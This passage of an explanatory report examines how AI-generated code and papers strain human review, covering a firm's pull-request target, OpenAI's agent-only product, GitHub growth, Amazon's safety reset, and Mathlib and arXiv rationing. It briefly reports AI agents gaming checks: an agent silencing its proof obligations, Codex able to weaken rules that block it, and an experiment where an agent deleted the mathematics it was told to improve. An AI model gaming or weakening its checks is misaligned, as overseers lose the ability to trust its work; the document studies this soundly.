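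The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Little changed when the email arrived. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and increased further with use, and the main estimate is that AI had raised it by about 50% by the end. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users, so it is unknown how much of it AI caused.

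Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target for pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total. Reviewers therefore received more changes, and longer ones.

### What the reviewers did

By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. AI reviewers took on much of the extra load. The share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the human share within months of the email. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

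The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of pull requests without commenting. Applying these percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 gives approximate numbers for the whole company.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
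| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Reviewers may have read some changes carefully before approving them without comment, so comments are only a rough sign of attention.

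Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues call this a bypass, but since the company introduced it deliberately, it is better described as loosening by narrowing the scope of human review. The silent approvals are harder to classify, because reviewers can read less and less while still fully complying with a rule that every change needs a colleague's approval.

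Automatic approval also shortened overall waiting times because fewer changes went through a full human review, even though that review had become slower. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first version of the code to the final decision. That figure fell in early 2026, but among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

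AI-written code was not easier to review either. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision, although they needed no more rounds of revision.

### What a steady revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. As human review decreased, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier.

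These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If human reviewers had been stopping many faults that show up as soon as code runs, reverts should have jumped when about a fifth of changes stopped getting human review. Either the AI reviewers and tests caught most of those faults, or the missing human reviews would have caught few of them.

A steady revert rate is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to find. The rate depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of the faults people notice, and how often they undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 6% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of those, so 3% of changes end in a revert. If the faulty share rises to 9% but the team notices and reverts only a third, the rate is still 3%. Something like this could happen if engineers read less of the code and an agent can write a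 patch in minutes.

The data also end in April 2026, shortly after the steepest growth, so they cannot include a security hole found a year later. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, users would meet about three times as many faults, because there were three times as many changes.

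### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI went further with one internal product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that let Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. The first commit was in late August 2025. Five months later the project had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of the directing, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo, an OpenAI engineer, estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

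The million lines average about 670 per pull request. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so if people had been required to read all of the code, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day. Human review is optional. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve it, and often merges it too. Since OpenAI's reviewer misses a larger share of the faults in Codex's code than in human-written code, agreement among agents is weaker evidence than the same number of independent human approvals.

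The project has "minimal blocking merge gates". Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to, but says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

The argument is sound under certain conditions. Let D be the cost of delaying a change, m the chance that a gate would catch a fault in it, and A and B the costs of dealing with that fault after and before merging. Merging first is cheaper when

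$$D > m\,(A - B).$$

Suppose a delay loses the team 30 minutes, one change in ten has a fault that review would catch, and fixing the fault takes two hours after merging or half an hour before. Reviewing before merging then saves an average of nine minutes of repair per change, which is less than the 30 minutes lost to the delay, so the team should merge first and correct later.

A later pull request can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked password or a payment to a thief. If one change in a hundred could delete customers' data and do damage equal to 200 hours of work, the expected damage is about two hours per change, and the gate is worth the wait.

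The team also has to find the fault before correcting it. A slightly wrong calculation may run for months while other code comes to depend on it. And A should include any harm to outsiders, which firms have little reason to count, as Catalini and colleagues argue.

The policy was fairly safe for OpenAI's product, a test version with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who expected faults and could report them. Corrections could still take a lot of time. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones, and the team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, clearing up what it called "AI slop". Agents now search for departures from written principles and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute.

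The team also often reruns flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code. Rerunning them reduces the friction from these false rejections but also loosens the gate. If a test wrongly fails 5% of the time and one pass in two runs is enough, only 0.25% of correct changes stay blocked. But a real fault that shows up in half of all runs would get through 75% of the time instead of 50%.

### The rules that became stricter

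Although human review became optional, the same team enforced the structure of its code more strictly than most small teams do. It divided each part of the product into fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. Functions that many parts shared, such as login, had to enter through a single interface. Automatic checks rejected code that broke these rules, and other checks covered names, log format, file size and reliability requirements.

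Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, and people might find the rules pedantic. Agents need the rules earlier because they repeat mistakes quickly. The team wrote the error messages for agents too, and each one includes instructions for fixing the fault. An agent can then correct its change and try again without taking up anyone's time.

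As with the eBPF verifier, people decide on a rule once and do not have to review each change, and here the repair loop handles most rejections. When written guidance is not enough, the team turns it into an automatic check, so one review comment can improve thousands of later changes.

The team thus relaxed the checks that took people's time and tightened those that took machine time. But the two kinds of check catch different faults. A rule about layers, for example, cannot catch an invoice that doesn't add up or a feature that users didn't want. Codex also wrote the checks and can merge its own changes, so it could in principle weaken a rule that blocks it, much as Philipp's agent silenced its proof obligations.

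Lopopolo gives no figures on faults, and OpenAI sells the agent that did the work. The account is therefore better evidence of how such a team operates than of how good its code is. Lopopolo also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the structure of a product written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

### More code than finished software

Both companies were unusually keen on AI, but output has also grown widely elsewhere. GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, averaged 43.2 million merged pull requests a month in 2025, according to its *Octoverse*. By August 2026 the monthly figure was about 130 million, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Monthly commits, or saved sets of changes, had doubled since April to 2.9 billion.

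In October 2025 GitHub started work on increasing its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because of agents. This planning target doesn't forecast how much code people will have to review, but no company can expect to hire 30 times as many reviewers.

Automatic checks also need capacity. On 17 August, GitHub had an outage of nearly eight hours after traffic reached a new peak and part of a data centre failed to keep up. The outage also affected the service that runs many projects' tests. In April, a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes before adding them to a project, had undone earlier work in 658 projects. The finished code could be wrong even when the changes had passed every check, so the queue belongs in the trusted base.

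Much of the extra code does not become finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Four large app stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

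Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula for finished output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where M is the machine's contribution, H is people's, and both start at 1. If M rises by 180% and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. Unlimited machine work would raise it by only 26%. But if people could then contribute just 10% more, output would rise by nearly another 10%.

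The low figure for releases doesn't show that review gates are the only bottleneck, because people also have to decide what to build and whether it is ready. The estimate does explain why a company with plenty of agents would look first to automate or remove the steps that still need people.

### Review on open-source projects

Automating review has so far made decisions faster without making reviews better. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared each project's reviews before it used AI reviewers, after it introduced language models that comment on code, and after it introduced agents that can also run tools and look up context. Reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects.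 No combination of people and AI consistently did better than people alone on both speed and quality.

Zhong and colleagues measured review quality by counting six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines, an empty description, or a decision that took more than two days. These indicate a poor process, not faulty code. Another sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, and AI reviewers count. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything would therefore always trigger this warning, even if its human reviews had not changed. The measure also has the opposite bias, because a change that only an AI reviewed still counts as reviewed.

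Their speed measure divides waiting time by the size of the change. A 200-line change that takes one day scores five days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes three days scores three, so it counts as more efficient. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so some of the apparent gain may come from size.

Studies of how often people review agents' work disagree even more. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by agents. Some maintainers read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person looked at is at most 84%.

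Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then started to review it normally, which is the opposite of what happened at the company with the doubling target.

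How reassuring this is depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. In 21.5% of human-written ones, only the author examined the change. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who made the request counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

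Heavy automation seems to affect human review more than AI use as such. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, human review fell below 30% for accounts that submit pull requests automatically. For other contributors, the gap in review between AI-assisted and other work disappeared once each contributor counted equally. Colleagues can still review the work of someone who writes somewhat more with AI's help, but probably not hundreds of changes from one account.

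Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty with the volume than those who didn't. Low adoption doesn't explain this, since 82% of the developers surveyed had used AI for review and 93% had seen an AI reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing.

### Deadlines and competition

The doubling target comes closest to direct evidence that a deadline can loosen a gate. Engineers had a merge target to reach by a fixed date, and merges counted toward it no matter how carefully anyone had reviewed them. Human review then declined, and automatic approval began in the last months of the period.

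But the change in review affected everyone at the company at once, so He and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. The timing also suggests that volume mattered more than the emailed order, which barely changed output on its own, while the pressure on reviewers grew as AI use spread. A company with the same growth and no target might have made the same choices. Separating the two causes would require comparing several companies whose AI output grew equally fast but whose deadlines differed.

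The evidence on competition is even weaker. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools. These policies push people to produce more with AI, but they do not show that either company reviewed its code less carefully. Lopopolo removed gates because human attention was scarce, and the account mentions no rival.

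### Amazon adds friction

Failures can push a company to tighten review. In early March 2026, Amazon's online shop had several outages. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that one on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March to 6.3 million. According to internal documents that several outlets reported, Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automatic reliability checks. The documents called this "controlled friction".

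Accounts differ on whether AI caused the failures. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for a meeting about them. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page.

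Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. These denials are consistent with the reported reset, which applied to important systems regardless of who or what had written the code.

Amazon's cloud business tightened a different gate after a disruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", according to the technology news site The Stack, but denied that an AI agent had caused the problem. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said one of the two outages the newspaper described had never affected its cloud business.

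The retail reset covered only the systems where faults are most expensive, and the case for merging first is weakest there. Amazon also had an unusually strong reason to act, because it loses sales immediately when its own shop cannot take orders. A company whose faults mainly expose its customers' data may not lose money for months, if ever.

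## Mathlib and arXiv: limiting submissions instead of lowering the standard

Amazon slowed changes to its most important systems, but an organisation with too few reviewers can also accept less work. In the load formula for the invented company, better tools and looser rules both reduce the hours people spend on each change, while rationing reduces N, the number of changes. A company that wants more output has little reason to ration. Mathlib and arXiv, which both depend heavily on volunteers, have done so in different ways.

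Mathlib is the main mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean, which checks every proof in it. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators screen out work that falls short of scholarly standards, but nobody checks whether the results are right.

### Why correct proofs still wait for a reader

Mathlib has always required human review, even though Lean rejects incorrect proofs by itself. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same mathematics can usually be formalized in several ways, some much easier to build on than others. Choosing well takes expertise, which newcomers acquire through review.

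Mathlib, for example, has no separate definition of vector spaces, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). It defines modules, a more general idea in which the numbers used for scaling need not allow division, and treats vector spaces as a special case. Someone could define vector spaces separately and prove a hundred theorems about them. Lean would accept every one, but adding them would give Mathlib two versions of the same subject, and theorems about one would not automatically apply to the other.

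A correct proof can also establish something its author did not mean. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem stated without accounting for this may be true but useless. Mathlib's developers have a prototype tool that warns about this mistake.

In new mathematics, nearly every change therefore still needs specification review, because someone has to judge the statement of each new theorem, however reliable the proof checker is.

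### A queue that lasts for months

*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that Mathlib had 140,000 lines, 73 contributors and 11 maintainers, who have the final say on what goes in. By August 2026 it had 770 contributors and 28 maintainers, and *OPAL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts its length at over 2.4 million lines. That is about 86,000 lines per maintainer, up from about 13,000 in 2019. The earlier count left out blank lines and comments, so the real increase is probably somewhat smaller.

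The number of maintainers has barely changed recently. It was already 28 in January 2025 (Rothgang 2025, *Scaling mathlib*). Other experienced members can recommend a pull request, and they do so for about a third of those merged, but a maintainer still has to approve it.

Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in the summer of 2025. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* put the number at just under 2,000 that September. Many of these were waiting for their authors or another change, not for a reviewer. Liu and colleagues found 27,594 commits between August 2023 and July 2026, or about 770 a month. If each commit is one merged pull request, merging 2,000 would take more than two and a half months at that rate, and the average maintainer already approves slightly more than one every working day.

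In a 13 May 2026 snapshot of the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue*, the 26 pull requests that had gone longest without an update had spent between 18 and 112 days in review, with a median of about 53. The typical wait was probably shorter, since these were the most neglected pull requests in the queue. The one that had waited 112 days contained a proof of the pentagonal number theorem, a classical result about infinite products.

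Waiting itself rations submissions, but crudely, since it discourages contributors whether or not their work is good. The Lean community now advises people who want to move quickly to publish a separate project that builds on Mathlib.

### Saving reviewers' time

Mathlib's developers have also worked hard to reduce friction in the review process. GitHub shows when someone last touched a pull request, so a passing comment can make a neglected one look recently active. Mathlib's own dashboard shows the total time each pull request has spent waiting for review and whether the author or a reviewer has to act next. Another tool suggests reviewers based on their expertise and capacity.

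More than 50 automatic checks, called linters, look for poor style and common mistakes, so reviewers can spend their time on design. One linter warns about proof steps that are likely to break when someone improves another part of the library. None of this lets weaker work through, and the linters make the standard slightly stricter.

Language models have been less helpful in judging which pull requests are ready to merge. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), tests this on real pull requests. Liu and colleagues cite its finding that, on pull requests that had already passed Lean's checks, the best models did no better than chance or than a model that approved everything.

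### Rules for AI-written contributions

Mathlib does not limit the number of pull requests or ban AI. Contributors must disclose which AI tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all the code. They may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or in the community's chat. A label marks pull requests generated by a language model.

According to the contribution guide, AI-written code missed Mathlib's standard "by a large margin" as of March 2026. In August, Rothgang still thought it wasn't good enough and warned that careless AI contributions could burn out reviewers. By then AI had written formal proofs of several major theorems, including the odd order theorem, which people had first formalised in 2012. AI could therefore produce difficult, correct proofs that still did not meet Mathlib's standard.

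Requiring contributors to understand everything they submit limits submissions, because a person can study only so many lines a week, no matter how many an agent writes. It also helps keep review useful for teaching. A maintainer who explains a design to a newcomer may get a better contribution next time, and perhaps a future reviewer, but loses that benefit if the newcomer pastes the explanation into a chatbot. The rule is hard to enforce because a reviewer can't easily tell whether someone understands the code without spending the time the rule is meant to save.

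Mathlib also has an unusually strong reason to hold its standard, because its maintainers must look after whatever they accept. Liu and colleagues found that 41.4% of commits since the move to the current version of Lean added no new mathematics. These commits shortened proofs, removed duplicates, reorganised files or generalised theorems, and 62% of them touched more than one file. Senior maintainers do most of this work, so merging poor code to clear the queue would give them more to do later.

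### Every addition makes the library slower to check

When a file changes, Lean has to recheck the files that depend on it, so a change near the foundations can mean rechecking much of the library. Baanen and colleagues describe constant work to keep this manageable. A server benchmarks every change to the main version, and a bot reports any measurement that moves by 5% or more.

Lean spends much of the computing time searching for facts that mathematicians leave unstated, such as that the real numbers have an order compatible with addition. The search is slowest when it fails, because Lean has to try every possibility first. One redesign made these failures faster and cut the number of instructions needed to build Mathlib by 19%. Another sped up the build by 6%.

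The library's growth soon offsets such gains. If the computation needed for a build rises in proportion to the library's length, a 19% reduction is cancelled once the library is 23% longer. Mathlib grew by about 26%, from 1.9 to 2.4 million lines, in the roughly one year between the two papers. Only 1.0% of commits were mainly about performance.

Agents could take over some of this upkeep. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve 18 other Lean projects, for example by shortening proofs or reducing the computation needed to check them. It made a genuine improvement in 122 of 162 tasks. Software that the agent couldn't change enforced a rule that the main theorems stay the same.

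When the researchers removed that rule, 48% of the apparent improvements failed a later check, most often because the agent had deleted the mathematics it was supposed to improve. Telling the agent the rule without enforcing it reduced this to 7%. Mathlib would be harder to protect than these projects, which each exist to prove a few marked theorems. Other people build on results all over Mathlib, so much more of it has to stay intact.

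### arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The last of those months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. The slowness of writing had protected the gate, as in de Moura's point about code, and AI removed that protection. Moderators now see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies split into several papers.

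arXiv tightened its rules several times before it set a number. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, describes the sequence. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require an endorsement from an established author for newcomers, who had previously needed only an academic email address. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

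Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month. The cap covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), so a careless submission uses up half the month's allowance. A limit of three papers under consideration at once had applied since 2024. Boboris calls the new cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

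Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. October also has one more day than September, and submissions vary with the academic year. The cap did not reverse the growth in its first month, but we can't tell from one month how many papers would have arrived without it.

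The cap counts only the papers a person submits, not those they co-wrote but someone else submitted. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. The cap also doesn't prevent most of the growth in submissions if that growth comes from many people each writing slightly more.

Even a successful cap might barely reduce the total number of submissions, though it could save a larger share of moderators' time. Suppose 31,000 people submit one paper each in a month, 2,500 submit two and 800 submit five, which makes 40,000 papers. A limit of two per person would remove 2,400 papers, or 6%, and about two months of ordinary growth would replace them. But if papers from the 800 most prolific people take moderators 30 minutes each and all others take ten, the cap would save 15% of the moderators' time.

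ArXiv's complaint is mainly about time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors sends many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. Moderators' hours and the delay before a paper appears would therefore be better measures of whether the cap works than the number of submissions.

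### Who pays for rationing

The best figures on what limiting submissions saves and loses come from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For its 2027 meeting, it limits submissions from author groups with no member on its reviewing committee. In the previous round, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Many of the weaker papers were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but ICLR also says "many were excellent papers".

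Suppose the conference accepts 30% of committee members' papers, a figure invented for illustration. Of 1,000 papers from outsiders, it would send 750 to full review and accept about 113. Refusing all 1,000 would spare reviewers 750 papers but lose about 113 good ones, or one for every six or seven spared. A limit per person should lose fewer, because authors can hold back their weakest work, though how many fewer depends on how well they can judge it. Some of arXiv's most prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output, but a cap on submissions would apply equally to them and to people who submit whatever a model writes.

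ICLR's limit favours insiders by design, though authors can avoid it by contributing a reviewer, which also increases reviewing capacity. arXiv's endorsement rule favours them too. Jones (2026) reports that people who had already posted in a subject section did not need an endorsement there, while a newcomer has to find an established author in the field to endorse them. The monthly cap is less one-sided. It restricts prolific established researchers and rarely affects someone with a first paper, but a productive person who works alone has no co-author to submit the next paper. These are inferences from the rules, and testing them would require comparing how many newcomers got through before and after the rules took effect.

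At Mathlib, the bias comes mostly from what its maintainers know. According to its guide, they may turn away topics outside their interests because they could not maintain the code. The guide also encourages contributors to find their own reviewers, which is easier for people who already know the community. Two practices described in the Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* partly offset this bias: anyone may review, and the dashboard has a section for new contributors' pull requests.

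Other places already exist for work that Mathlib does not accept. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a library called "merely true", which would merge AI-written proofs without human review if Lean accepted them. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would delete every file that no longer compiled, and agents would repair and restore them. thequantummilkman, who quotes the plan in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, liked the idea but worried that large parts of the library would regularly disappear.

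Rothgang lists several existing outlets. Tau Ceti is an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib, and LeanPool collects significant projects even if their definitions conflict. Palomar indexes formal results and audits their main statements. These outlets reduce the load on Mathlib's reviewers with little loss of correctness, because Lean can still check every proof. Their users lose some consistency between definitions and have to judge for themselves whether an unaudited statement means what its name suggests.

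arXiv has no equivalent, since no machine can vouch for an ordinary paper once it leaves the moderators' hands. Boboris reports that other open repositories are also receiving many more submissions per author, but this was happening before the cap, so it is not evidence that arXiv is sending them its rejected work. An author who has used up October's allowance can wait for November, or put the paper on a personal website the same day with no moderator at all.
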